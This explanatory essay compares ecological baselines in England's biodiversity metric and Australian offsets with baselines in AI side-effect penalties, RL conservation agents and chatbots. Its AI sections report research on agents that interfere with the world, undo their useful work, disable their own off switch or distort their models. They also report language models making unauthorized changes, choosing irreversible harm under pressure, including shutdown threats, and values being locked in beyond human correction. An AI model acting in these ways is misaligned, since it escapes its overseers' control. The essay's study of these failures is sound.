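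These developers promised 20.5 per cent more units on 34 per cent less open green space. If we leave out the units from gardens and other urban habitats, the average remaining hectare would have to score about 80 per cent more than before. They planned to replace large areas of ordinary land with smaller areas of better habitat, some of which would take decades to mature. Much of the lost land was farmland, so the fall in area may overstate the harm. The overall effect on wildlife depends on whether the better habitat appears and whether a higher score means more wildlife.

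People who devised the metric's early framework recommended requiring developers to replace at least as much area as they destroy. The government didn't adopt this rule, and Defra's current guide confirms that there is no minimum ratio. The rule would have stopped developers from exchanging area for promised quality, though zu Ermgassen and colleagues note that it might also discourage them from creating better habitat.

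They also tested how far the scores depend on judgement. Seven grassland specialists read the survey information for 13 patches of grass, with the original grades removed. They agreed with the original surveyor on both habitat type and condition only 31 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of the true error rate, because the sample was tiny and the specialists worked from reports without visiting the fields. But a council officer who has to check an assessment often has only the report too, and in the invented field, changing a single grade turned a gain into a large loss.

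### Whether units track plants, birds and insects

*England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared the metric's units with wildlife records from 24 long-studied sites. The records included about 1,000 small vegetation plots at 23 sites, bird counts from eight and butterfly counts from 13. Jo Treweek, a co-author, had helped to devise the framework on which the metric is based.

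Plots with more units per hectare had slightly more plant species, about 1 per cent more for each additional unit, and their plants tended to be rarer and to have declined more. If this relationship between sites also held for changes within a site, a 10 per cent improvement to a grassland with 12 units per hectare would add about a seventh of a species to a plot with 12 species. Units didn't predict the number of threatened plants or any of the measures for birds and butterflies. The researchers acknowledge that, with only eight bird sites, they could easily have missed a real relationship.

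Some of the scoring rules help to explain the weak results. The condition checks are based partly on a scheme for farmland, so creeping thistles and nettles can count against a grassland even though many insects feed on them. All cropland gets the lowest condition score, but the only plots with more than one nationally threatened plant species were in a wheat experiment at Rothamsted, in Hertfordshire, where nobody has used herbicide since 1968.

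Beetles and spiders move less than birds, so they should respond more closely to the quality of a single field. For *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity* (2025), Duffus, Atkins and colleagues caught them in cups sunk into the ground, in 14 patches of grassland and arable land in 2022 and another 22 in 2023. The researchers found no reliable relationship between the score and the number of animals or species. Seven nationally scarce species turned up about as often in low-scoring patches as in high-scoring ones. With only 36 patches in three southern counties, the study can't rule out a modest link, but a strong one should have shown up.

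Both groups studied places where nobody was trying to raise the score. Their tests were therefore fairly favourable to the metric, because Goodhart's law implies that the link between the score and biodiversity will weaken once developers choose habitats for the units they earn.

### Habitat that nobody checks

If the new grassland in the invented field reaches only poor condition, the finished site is worth 16.2 units, even without any reduction for risk. That is a 19 per cent loss instead of the approved 12.8 per cent gain, and someone would have to visit the grassland to detect it.

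Developers must maintain significant on-site improvements for at least 30 years. But about 95 per cent of the units that zu Ermgassen and colleagues counted were on land the developers would own or manage, and most of the new monitoring arrangements applied to units bought elsewhere. Councils mainly respond to complaints about breaches of planning rules, and official guidance encouraged them to act only where there was serious harm to a local public amenity. A resident might report a missing playground, but is unlikely to notice that a grassland is in poor condition rather than the moderate condition planned. *Fixing the gaps in England's 'biodiversity net-gain' policy*, from the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, describes the same difference in oversight and adds that planning departments usually lack ecologists.

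A larger study of the six councils, *Improving the ecological outcomes of compensatory conservation by addressing governance gaps* (2023), covered major developments from 2020 to 2022. It estimated that 27 per cent of all units were at high risk of never appearing, because they depended on good on-site habitat that nobody was likely to inspect. It also found a simple calculation error in 21 per cent of applications, and councils had approved about half of those.

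These are estimates of risk, but a 2024 survey checked what developers had built. Researchers at the University of Sheffield, working with the campaign group Wild Justice, visited 42 new housing developments and found 53 per cent of the ecological features that developers had promised, such as hedges and nest boxes. Excluding newly planted trees, they found only 34 per cent. The developments received permission before the 10 per cent duty applied, so the survey is more a test of the enforcement system that the duty relies on than of the duty itself.

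None of this proves that developers deliberately game the score, because careless surveyors and overworked councils can produce the same errors. However, earlier research on England's offset trials found that developers used their stronger position to bargain down the compensation they owed, and ecological consultants work for clients who benefit from a low baseline.

### Australian offsets and the forest that was going to disappear

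England's metric uses a site's present state as the baseline. Many Australian offset schemes have instead used a counterfactual baseline in which nature is already declining. Under these schemes, a developer who clears a forest can earn credit by protecting another one, on the assumption that people would otherwise have cleared or degraded part of it.

In 2015 Martine Maron and colleagues examined these assumptions in offset policies across Australia. Some implied that unprotected vegetation would lose as much as 4.2 per cent of its extent or condition every year. On average, the assumed rates of loss were more than five times recent rates of vegetation loss.

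Suppose a mining company clears 50 hectares of forest and protects 100 hectares elsewhere for 20 years. The table compares the steepest assumed rate with one a fifth as high.

| | Assumed loss of 4.2% a year | Actual loss of 0.84% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forest left after 20 years without protection | 42.4 ha | 84.5 ha |
| Loss that protection prevents | 57.6 ha | 15.5 ha |
| Forest the company clears | 50 ha | 50 ha |
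| **Net result** | **7.6 ha gain** | **34.5 ha loss** |

The company can claim a gain of 7.6 hectares even though the forest has shrunk from 150 hectares to 100. Even if the steep assumption is correct, the "gain" only means that the forest has shrunk a little less than predicted.

Protecting a threatened forest has value, and a baseline that ignored real threats would understate it. But the company earns more credit the more forest loss the baseline predicts, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the protection. A government that successfully restricted clearing would also reduce the credit available from protecting forests, which gives it a reason to keep the predicted loss high.

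The English Act doesn't give credit for preventing an assumed decline, so its baseline is harder to manipulate in this way. But it assumes the field would have stayed the same without the development. If the owner had been about to restore it as a meadow, the reported gain is too large.

### The case for a crude count

A surveyor can calculate biodiversity units from a site visit and a free spreadsheet, and an objecting neighbour can repeat the calculation. Counting birds, beetles and butterflies properly takes several seasons and several specialists. When nothing was counted, developers argued over each site separately, and losses often went unrecorded.

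The metric also makes the best habitat expensive to build on. A hectare of the finest meadow scores 24 units and a hectare of poor sown grass scores 2, so compensating for the meadow takes 12 times as many units. Hull City Council's *Biodiversity net gain* warns developers that valuable habitat can make a scheme unviable or lead them to leave part of a site undeveloped. In these cases, developers' efforts to cut costs help wildlife. The policy has also increased the amount of compensation. The 2021 sample included plans for 468 hectares of new or improved habitat, while the best previous academic estimate for all the offsets in England was 53 hectares.

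Defra acknowledges that units are only a proxy and no substitute for expert advice, and it has added rules to limit the worst exchanges. Defra's *The statutory biodiversity metric* (2024) explains that developers must replace highly distinctive habitats with the same type. They can't make up for a lost stream with grassland, because watercourses and hedgerows have separate units. Ancient woodland and other irreplaceable habitats are outside the calculation, and developers must agree separate compensation for any damage to them. These rules protect rare habitats better than an improved formula could, but they don't restore birds or insects that the score doesn't count.

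The June 2026 edition of Defra's guide covers nationally significant infrastructure, such as large power and transport projects. These projects can dig up low-value habitat and count it as retained if they restore it within five years, while other developments have only two. In December 2025 ministers said they would exempt sites smaller than 0.2 hectares. That should give councils more time for large sites, where most of the habitat is. It could also encourage an owner to divide a 0.6-hectare plot into four applications of 0.15 hectares, unless councils treat them as a single site.

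### What better inspection would and wouldn't fix

Even if inspectors visited the invented field every summer and made sure the new grassland stayed in moderate condition, the developer would still want to fit in as many houses as possible. Reaching the required 22 units takes 2.9 hectares of grassland, or 2.5 hectares with the 15 per cent bonus for following the local nature plan. The bonus is meant to put habitat where wildlife most needs it, but here it frees land for more housing. The fault lies with the indicators, not with any cheating. They let a better location make up for a smaller area, just as they let an insect-rich patch of nettles lower a grassland's grade.

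More accurate indicators wouldn't correct the baseline. Even a perfect count of every beetle would still compare the development with last year's sown grass, and a perfect map of Australian forest couldn't show how much would have disappeared without protection. An older baseline wouldn't be an easy replacement in England either. To exceed the 1940 meadow by 10 per cent, the developer would need 264 units, but turning the whole field into neutral grassland in good condition, with no houses, would provide only 96. A historical baseline makes more sense for judging whether the country's wildlife is recovering than for deciding what one developer must provide.

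Fixing weak checking requires money more than ecological research. The metric's allowance for difficulty can't replace inspection, because it depends on the habitat and is the same whether the developer hires a skilled contractor or scatters the cheapest seed. A developer looking for savings would probably cut spending on habitat work first, since promising grassland in moderate condition costs no more than promising it in poor condition if nobody checks the result.

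## Baselines in AI agents that are penalized for side effects

Defra has added rules to its metric to block some of the cheapest ways of raising a score. AI researchers face a similar problem with agents, programs that choose actions to earn a numerical reward. A designer can specify the agent's task but can't list everything it should leave alone. If a robot is rewarded for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will break the vase unless the designer has also penalized breaking vases. Some researchers have therefore tried penalizing change in general, so that an agent does its task and alters little else.

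### The baseline problem

A penalty on change needs a "default world" to compare with. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, call the difficulty of choosing one "the baseline problem". Most proposals subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

**Total reward = task reward − β × d(sₜ, bₜ)**

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, bₜ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets how much the distance matters. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough to keep the robot from walking through the vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that the robot will still break eggs to make an omelette.

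Researchers have mainly used three baselines. In the table, N(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Nᵗ(s) is the state after t such steps.

| Baseline | Formula | Default world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | bₜ = s₀ | The world when the agent started |
| Inaction | bₜ = Nᵗ(s₀) | The world had the agent never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | bₜ = N(sₜ₋₁) | The world if the agent stops acting now |

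### Sushi, a vase and a winding road

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests these baselines in grid worlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do without touching the dish. But under the starting-state baseline, the person eating the sushi counts as a change to the world, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. The researchers call this interference.

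In another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase is a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. This behavior, where an agent undoes its own useful work to get closer to the default, is called offsetting.

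*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent both faults. Each comparison starts from the current state of the world, so a rescued vase becomes part of the default. Looking only one step ahead would miss delayed harm, because a vase that the agent puts on the belt is still intact at the next step. Both groups therefore simulate two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't, and the agent stays idle afterwards in both.

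The stepwise baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. In an example from Krakovna's group, an agent drives a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee inside spills, so the agent is not penalized if it spills the coffee itself.

The results below are for relative reachability, one of the group's measures of change, in the version that also counts delays. In the third grid, a box blocks the agent's way, and an agent that takes the shortest path pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out.

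| Grid | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase | Saves the vase | Puts it back to break | Saves the vase |
| Box | Keeps it out of the corner | Keeps it out of the corner | Keeps it out of the corner |

Agents with no penalty usually left the sushi alone and almost always saved the vase, so the penalties caused the interference and offsetting. The successes are weaker evidence than these failures, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the β for each test that scored best on a hidden measure of what they wanted the agent to do. A designer who had such a measure for a real task could put it in the reward and would hardly need the penalty.

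### Measuring change by what remains possible

The simplest measure of change is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. With this measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines. Relative reachability instead averages over every state the world could be in:

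**d = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)**

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, and n is the number of states. R ranges from 0, if the agent can't reach x, to 1, if it is already there. A box in the corner puts more states out of reach than a box against a wall, so the penalty is larger.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent estimates how well it could still pursue each one after an action:

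**Penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)**

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could reach on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Turner's group tested the method in five grids with 30 randomly generated goals, none of which described a side effect. The full version passed all five. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was moving toward a person, and with the inaction baseline it put a rescued vase back on the belt. A version that penalized only losses of ability disabled its own off switch, because staying on increases what an agent can achieve. Penalizing gains as well prevented this.

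As few as five random goals could be enough, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same things. That is more likely in a small grid, where a few objects matter to nearly every goal, than in a forest. The version that passed every test had a perfect model of its grid, while a version that learned without a model disabled the off switch.

### Work since 2019

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the method to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns grow and die on a grid. He reports that the method reduced side effects there without making the agent worse at its task.

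The baselines have proved harder to improve. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to undo its task. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had suggested allowing offsetting and continuing to reward the agent while its task stayed done. Lindner's group objects that this reward gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, and concludes that the field needs a new baseline.

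Researchers were still using the older stepwise inaction baseline several years later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for much the same reasons as Turner. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to agents built on language models, using scores from several overseers and a cautious default such as doing nothing.

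Another approach compares an agent's changes with what the user authorized instead of with a default world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made against a list of authorized changes. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs, although they had been instructed to ask. A permission list is easier to check than a forecast, but the test doesn't measure how much harm an action did. In a nature reserve, for example, an agent could flood and kill a wood by opening a sluice it had permission to open.

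### One reserve under three baselines

Suppose an agent runs the pumps, planting and tracks in a nature reserve. Woodland covers 40 per cent of the land when the agent starts. If the agent did nothing, the warming climate would reduce this by one percentage point a year, to 30 per cent after ten years. The designers penalize the agent for every percentage point that woodland cover is above or below the baseline.

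| Baseline | Cover that incurs no penalty in year 10 | What lowers the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 40% | Watering and replanting to stop the decline |
| Inaction | 30% | Undoing anything that saved or removed trees |
| Stepwise inaction | One point below the cover in year 9 | Letting the decline continue |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent keeps the woodland at 40 per cent, which is likely to cost more each year. If a run of wet years made the woodland spread, the agent would fell trees. This kind of interference is clearly a fault in the sushi restaurant, but a manager who has decided to resist climate change might want it here.

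Now suppose the managers reward the agent once for bringing a grove through a drought, and the grove makes up three per cent of the reserve. With the inaction baseline, cover in year 10 is 33 per cent and the default is 30, so the agent loses three points a year until it lets the grove die. The same baseline has the advantage that it keeps penalizing damage until the agent repairs it. If the agent clears two points of woodland for a track in year 5, it loses two points every year until it replants, or 12 by the end of year 10 if it never does.

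With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of two points for the track in year 5 and none afterwards, because by year 6 the clearing is part of the default. Replanting would bring a further penalty. The agent also receives no penalty for the climate's effects, which remove a quarter of the woodland over ten years, because cover of 39 per cent counts as normal in the first year, 38 in the second and 30 in the tenth.

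Resetting the baseline at every step closely resembles shifting baseline syndrome, with each step as a new generation, though neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues make the comparison. Here the designers reset the baseline on purpose, not because they have forgotten the earlier state. They do it to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's, and the agent is still penalized once for each loss it causes. Managers may mistakenly read ten years of low penalties as evidence that the woodland is all right. They could avoid this by keeping a separate record of the original 40 per cent.

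The stepwise baseline also fails to protect a low-lying wood that would flood and die without the pumps. The default future already contains dead trees, so the agent incurs little or no penalty for felling the wood.

The inaction and stepwise baselines both depend on a forecast, as Australian offsets do. If the agent's model wrongly predicts a decline to 25 per cent, the agent can clear five percentage points of woodland by year 10 and match the inaction baseline exactly. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent would have an incentive to distort its own model in this way.

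### Why a penalty on change doesn't choose an ecosystem

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this research is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. A low penalty therefore shows that the agent changed little, which is good only if the default was worth keeping. Turner's group states explicitly that each baseline carries an assumption about this. The starting-state baseline, for instance, assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent began. In a reserve that people drained and overgrazed long ago, the penalty would discourage the agent from repairing the damage.

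The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is good. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It will choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more harmless oxygen. In the reserve, a hectare of ancient oak counts the same as a hectare of young spruce. The designers could give the oak more weight, but then they would have to judge which woodland is better, which a general penalty on change was meant to avoid.

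Penalties for side effects have one advantage. Naiff and Goel suggest that people agree more readily about what counts as a large change than about what is good. For example, a manager who wants 40 per cent woodland and one who accepts 30 per cent would both call felling all the woodland a large change.

Preserving many possible goals takes this further by keeping choices open until people have decided what they want. Turner later described the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent the real goal only after it has started acting. Suppose the agent could fell the reserve's last old seed trees, and its auxiliary goals are woodland birds, meadow flowers and timber. If it does nothing, it could reach scores of 8, 6 and 6, and after felling it could reach 2, 7 and 3. The penalty is the total size of the changes divided by the
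total of the do-nothing scores, which is (6 + 1 + 3) / 20, or 0.5. This gives the agent a strong reason to leave the trees alone even though nobody has decided how much woodland there should be. If the designers leave woodland birds off the list, the penalty falls to 4/12, or 0.33. Choosing the goals therefore raises the same questions as choosing the indicators and weights in an index.

The method also protects the wrong party's choices because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, it preserves the agent's own options. An agent with pumps and a tree nursery may be able to restore an oak woodland long after the families who gathered acorns there have lost the use of it.

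In some places, doing nothing also closes off choices. Firs are shading out the oaks in the Klamath woodland because people stopped burning it. An agent with a stepwise baseline would be penalized for lighting the fire that could save the oaks, but not for letting them die.

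## How AI systems could fix one ecological baseline in place

An agent with a poor baseline can spoil one oak woodland, and the next manager may be able to repair it. The damage would be greater if many agencies relied on the same system and could no longer easily change what it aimed for. The worry can take the form of an argument:

1. Designers give an AI system one ecological baseline, or the system learns one from its training data.
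2. That baseline is wrong, or at least disputed, for some of the places where people use the system.
3. People use the system, or others like it, over large areas.
4. The baseline becomes hard to change, because of the system itself, the institutions around it or its effects on the land.
5. So one disputed baseline shapes many ecosystems for a long time.

There is good evidence that AI systems contain baselines and that ecologists dispute them. There is less evidence that these systems are used over large areas, since machines that act on ecosystems on their own mostly do narrow jobs, such as killing one species of starfish. The claim that a baseline would become hard to change rests mainly on theory, with some suggestive results from tests of language models.

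### Baselines written into a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and gradually learns to choose those that maximize the expected value of:

**r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …**

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained one such agent to set fishing quotas, with the catch as its reward. In their model, the best policy is to stop fishing whenever the stock falls below about half the size it would reach without fishing. The agent learned a policy close to this one without access to the equations. Over 100 simulations, it earned about as much reward as the best policy and left slightly more fish in the sea.

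The reward includes nothing about the past, but the simulation needs an estimate of how large the stock could grow. If the true figure is 100,000 tonnes, the agent should keep about 50,000 in the water. Scientists who estimate it from records that begin after decades of heavy fishing might get 40,000, and the agent would then aim for 20,000. Pauly's shifting baseline would be part of the simulation, and more training wouldn't remove it.

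This agent could still do better than human managers. Argentine hake declined sharply between 1986 and 2014, while catches fell only in proportion to the decline. The agent would have set lower quotas for most of that period and eventually closed the fishery, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

The second agent managed an ecosystem close to collapse. Its reward was bX − cA², where X is the state of the ecosystem, A is the effort put into protecting it, and b and c are fixed weights. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared it with a rule that cancels each year's environmental decline exactly, which amounts to holding conditions at their starting level. Under that rule, random shocks eventually pushed most simulated ecosystems past the threshold for collapse. The agent put in more effort at first, moved the ecosystem farther from the threshold and did better in the long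 run. In 3 runs out of 100, the ecosystem declined so far that the agent stopped protecting it.

So an agent that learns doesn't have to hold an ecosystem in one state, and can do better by not trying to. But this agent could change only its methods. The designers had decided that a high X was good and how much it was worth, and training gave the agent no way to change either decision.

CAPTAIN, a reserve planner that Daniele Silvestro and colleagues published in 2022, uses the same technique to choose which land to protect on a limited budget. Its designers can reward it for preventing species loss or for other goals, such as the economic value of the species it saves. In a test on Madagascar's endemic trees, it met conservation targets more reliably than a widely used planning program. When the reward depends on preventing losses, the baseline is the set of species alive at the start. This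 baseline is reasonable for a reserve planner, which can't protect extinct species, but it would be a poor guide to what a restored forest should contain.

A global index could also serve as a reward, because it gives a number to every piece of land. One candidate is the Ecosystem Integrity Index, which Samantha Hill and colleagues proposed in 2022. It scores structure, composition and function from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest of the three. Its baseline is the natural state that a place could support under current conditions, so the baseline can move with the climate, unlike a reference from 1800. For function, the index compares how much the vegetation grows with how much a model predicts would grow there naturally.

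This could harm the Klamath oak woodland. Suppose regular burning holds plant growth to 60 per cent of the model's prediction, while structure and composition both score 0.8. The index is then 0.6. If the burning stops and firs fill the gaps, growth might rise to 90 per cent of the prediction and the index to 0.8, provided the other scores don't change. An optimizer with this reward would stop the burning that Karuk families had practised for centuries. Applied worldwide, it would do the same wherever people had kept land open.

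*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "world-making" for choosing what a system can observe, what it can do and what it is rewarded for. An earlier, simpler method reduced the species-rich Tallapoosa River, below a hydroelectric dam, to three possible states and four patterns of water release. Reinforcement learning can handle far more detail, but someone still has to choose what to include. The paper also mentions a technique that infers the reward from examples of good decisions, but if those examples come from managers who aimed for closed forest, the system will probably learn to aim for closed forest too.

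### Defaults that chatbots learn

People can also pick up a baseline from a chatbot, even if nobody has written that baseline down. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT 30 questions about ecological restoration 1,000 times each and analysed the answers. About two-thirds of the evidence in the answers came from North America, Europe or Australia. Indigenous and community projects made up 2 per cent of the organizations mentioned. Trees accounted for almost 92 per cent of mentions of plant types, while savannas and drylands each made up 0.3 per cent of the ecosystems mentioned.

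Someone who followed this advice when restoring a native grassland might plant trees on it. But the questions were about experts, organizations and techniques, so the results don't show which past state ChatGPT would have recommended. The study also had no matching set of answers from human experts, and published research on restoration has some of the same gaps. The percentages are out of date because they come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

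Newer chatbots have been tested on a much smaller scale. Wartmann and Cary (2026), in *Digital nature in the AI era*, recorded what was shown and what was missing in 4,667 images from the websites and Instagram accounts of nine British rewilding groups. In August 2025 they also asked four chatbots for images of rewilding in Scotland and in England, and got eight in total. Both sets of images favoured scenic landscapes and popular animals. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, both mostly left out scrub, carcasses, reptiles and amphibians, and people who live and work on the land.

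Eight images are too few to show how often chatbots do this. An image of a glen doesn't specify which period it represents, but its baseline can still be disputed. Many Highland glens are empty because landlords evicted the tenants in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so a picture of an empty glen as restored nature may show the land as the evictions left it. The study didn't test whether seeing such pictures changes how anyone manages land.

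The Leverhulme Centre worries about "locking in these biases at scale", because future models will learn from today's images. The same could happen with text:

**p′ = (1 − q)p + qa**

Here p is the share of existing restoration advice that recommends planting trees, a is the share of chatbot advice that does, q is the fraction of new training text that chatbots wrote, and p′ is the share of advice in that new text that recommends planting trees. If p is 70 per cent, a is 90 per cent and q is a quarter, then p′ is 75 per cent. The next model would be trained on a narrower range of advice, even if no ecologist had changed their mind.

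Some evidence of such a loop comes from outside ecology. In 2025 Tianyi Qiu and colleagues reported that the variety of ideas in people's conversations with ChatGPT fell after OpenAI released new versions. That fits the theory, though other changes that came with the releases could also explain the drop. Developers can break the loop by choosing their training text more carefully, and conservation groups can help by publishing a wider range of pictures and advice.

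### The wildness creator

In *Designing Autonomy* (2017), landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, historian Laura Martin and ecologist Erle Ellis asked whether a machine could keep a place wild without people intervening. They imagined a "wildness creator", a learning system with sensors and machines that would strengthen nonhuman influences on a site while "countering all forms of human influence". The system would develop its own methods, which might include blocking artificial light, removing litter, redirecting water or sending drones to kill invasive species.

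They didn't recommend building it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for The Atlantic, the journalist Ed Yong quotes Cantrell saying the paper "has a tongue-in-cheek aspect". Ellis worried that even well-meaning managers "over-curate" natural places until everything in them reflects what people think is important. His example was underwater robots that kill crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, where the starfish is native. A system that learned for itself might find approaches that no person would have considered.

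The wildness creator's goal is freedom from human influence. To counter that influence, it would have to estimate what the site would be like without it, so it would need a counterfactual baseline even if it needs no historical one. If people have warmed a ravine by one degree, the system would have to decide whether to cool it. In the Klamath, Karuk burning is a human influence, so the system would presumably prevent it.

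*Designing Autonomy*, Inhabiting the Anthropocene's commentary on the paper, points out that the wildness creator lacks the clear destination and rules of the road that a driverless car has. Its designers would have to specify whether it could cull a species that became very common. The commentary adds that species would evolve in response to the machine, and some might evolve ways of getting it to improve their habitat. Even if the result were free of direct human control, the machine would still influence it.

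Galaz and Mouazen (2017) replied in *“New Wilderness” Requires Algorithmic Transparency* that choosing among conservation goals always involves values. As their title indicates, they wanted people to be able to see how such a system works. Ellis, Cantrell and Martin (2017) answered in the same issue with a letter, *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness*.

Transparency is a much easier safeguard to build into the wildness creator than human control. People could publish its goal and watch everything it did without touching the site. But if they could change the goal, the site would again depend on human decisions, which the design was supposed to end. If they couldn't change it, a mistaken baseline would stay in place for as long as the machines kept running, so the design comes closer to lock-in the more fully it succeeds.

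The ecologist Eric Higgs had a more practical objection. He told Yong that conservation works only when people are invested in caring for a place. A machine that keeps people out may leave nobody who knows the site well enough to notice that the baseline is wrong.

### AI systems that value ecosystems

Other researchers want AI systems to protect ecosystems for more than their usefulness to people. In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024, revised September 2025) argues that AI ethics focuses too narrowly on human values, and that adding the interests of other sentient beings isn't enough to keep AI from damaging the biosphere. But aiming to avoid damage doesn't by itself supply a baseline. If a spruce plantation is felled to restore the bog that preceded it, whether an AI system should treat the felling as damage or repair depends on which ecosystem is the baseline.

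Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, makes a more practical proposal called planet-centered AI. Designers would treat the integrity, resilience and limits of ecosystems as constraints from the start, and judge an AI system by its effects over time. One of her examples is a drone that reduces pesticide use. It scores well in each field, but if only large farms can afford it, it may help them take over land and expand monocultures.

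Pérez-Ortiz wants research to follow shared goals, such as those in national and international agendas, so the baseline would come largely from what governments had agreed. That baseline would have more legitimacy than one chosen by a programmer, but a shared global goal could also spread one baseline more widely. She reduces this risk by accepting that objectives are contested and change over time, and by requiring that people can monitor and revise systems used on the hardest problems.

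In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested what language models do when protecting living things conflicts with an assigned goal. The models had to choose between an option that was good for people, nature and AI, and one that did irreversible harm for a quick gain. The researchers increased the pressure in six steps, for instance by making one business metric the only measure of success or threatening to shut the model down. They compared an open model with three versions they had trained further on examples of mutually beneficial decisions.

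The table shows how many times each version chose irreversible harm in 22 scenarios. The last column gives results with no added pressure, but with the model instructed to use green language and let the business figures decide.

| Version | No pressure | Greatest pressure | Told to talk green and follow the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| Light training | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium training | 0 | 4 | 2 |
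| Heavy training | 0 | 7 | 13 |

All three trained versions resisted pressure much better than the original, although the most heavily trained one resisted least of the three. Northen and Wang ran each test once, and a software update alone noticeably changed the original model's score, so the order of the trained versions is less certain than the gap between them and the original. They also tested 21 models that companies offer to the public. Most expressed concern for nature and then chose the harmful option under pressure.

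The test mainly uses the present as its baseline, because harm means destroying something that exists now. It also includes cases where destruction is right, such as killing crop pests, and all four versions handled those correctly. The test doesn't show how a model would choose between two defensible baselines, such as the closed forest and the oak woodland.

The results bear on whether a baseline could become hard to change. After light training, an instruction to follow the business figures had almost no effect. That is welcome if the model is protecting a wetland, but a ranger's corrections might also have little effect on a model that had learned a mistaken baseline equally well. Because the training was small and cheap, anyone who controls the model's internal settings could probably retrain it, though a park that rents the model from a company may not be able to.

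### The general argument about lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could let one set of values persist indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how that same year. The goals of human institutions drift because members die, forget or change their minds. A digital system can store many copies of its goals and compare them to correct errors. An AI with human-level abilities could also apply those goals to new situations, much as a judge applies an old constitution. If an institution built on such systems were powerful enough to stop its rivals, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years. In 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse added that fast progress in AI could force people to make many lasting decisions within a few years.

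Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this kind of stability is possible, not that it is likely, and it would require systems far more capable and powerful than a reserve planner. An ecological baseline is also harder to protect from contrary evidence than a moral code. For example, if an agent keeps replanting a tree species that can no longer survive in a warming ravine, people will see that the trees are dying.

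But a baseline can do permanent damage in far less than a million years. Suppose a planning system directs forestry grants to old grassland for 20 years because its reference map shows forest there. The agency could correct the map in an afternoon, but the grassland plants might take centuries to return, if they return at all. This kind of lock-in is the more serious concern for now because it requires only ordinary software, a large budget and a slow review.

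### What fixed baselines are good for

People and institutions lock in baselines without AI, as they did with the Florida torreya's 1986 recovery plan and the American refuge policy. Critics of AI systems therefore have to show that these systems would be worse than those institutions, not just that they could lock in a baseline.

AI could also make baselines easier to revise. An agency with a good simulation could recalculate the reference values for a thousand lakes whenever it got better data, or show within days how a forest plan would look under five different baselines. But calculation causes only part of the delay, and a faster model wouldn't have settled the disputes over what people may do on American refuges.

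Some baselines should be hard to change, like the fixed date in England's rule against clearing land before a planning application. A fixed minimum, such as one for the area of ancient woodland, guards against gradual loss but leaves open what the rest of the landscape should look like. But a minimum can also be set on the wrong indicator. For example, a minimum for tree cover would protect the firs that are killing the Klamath oaks.

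### Remedies

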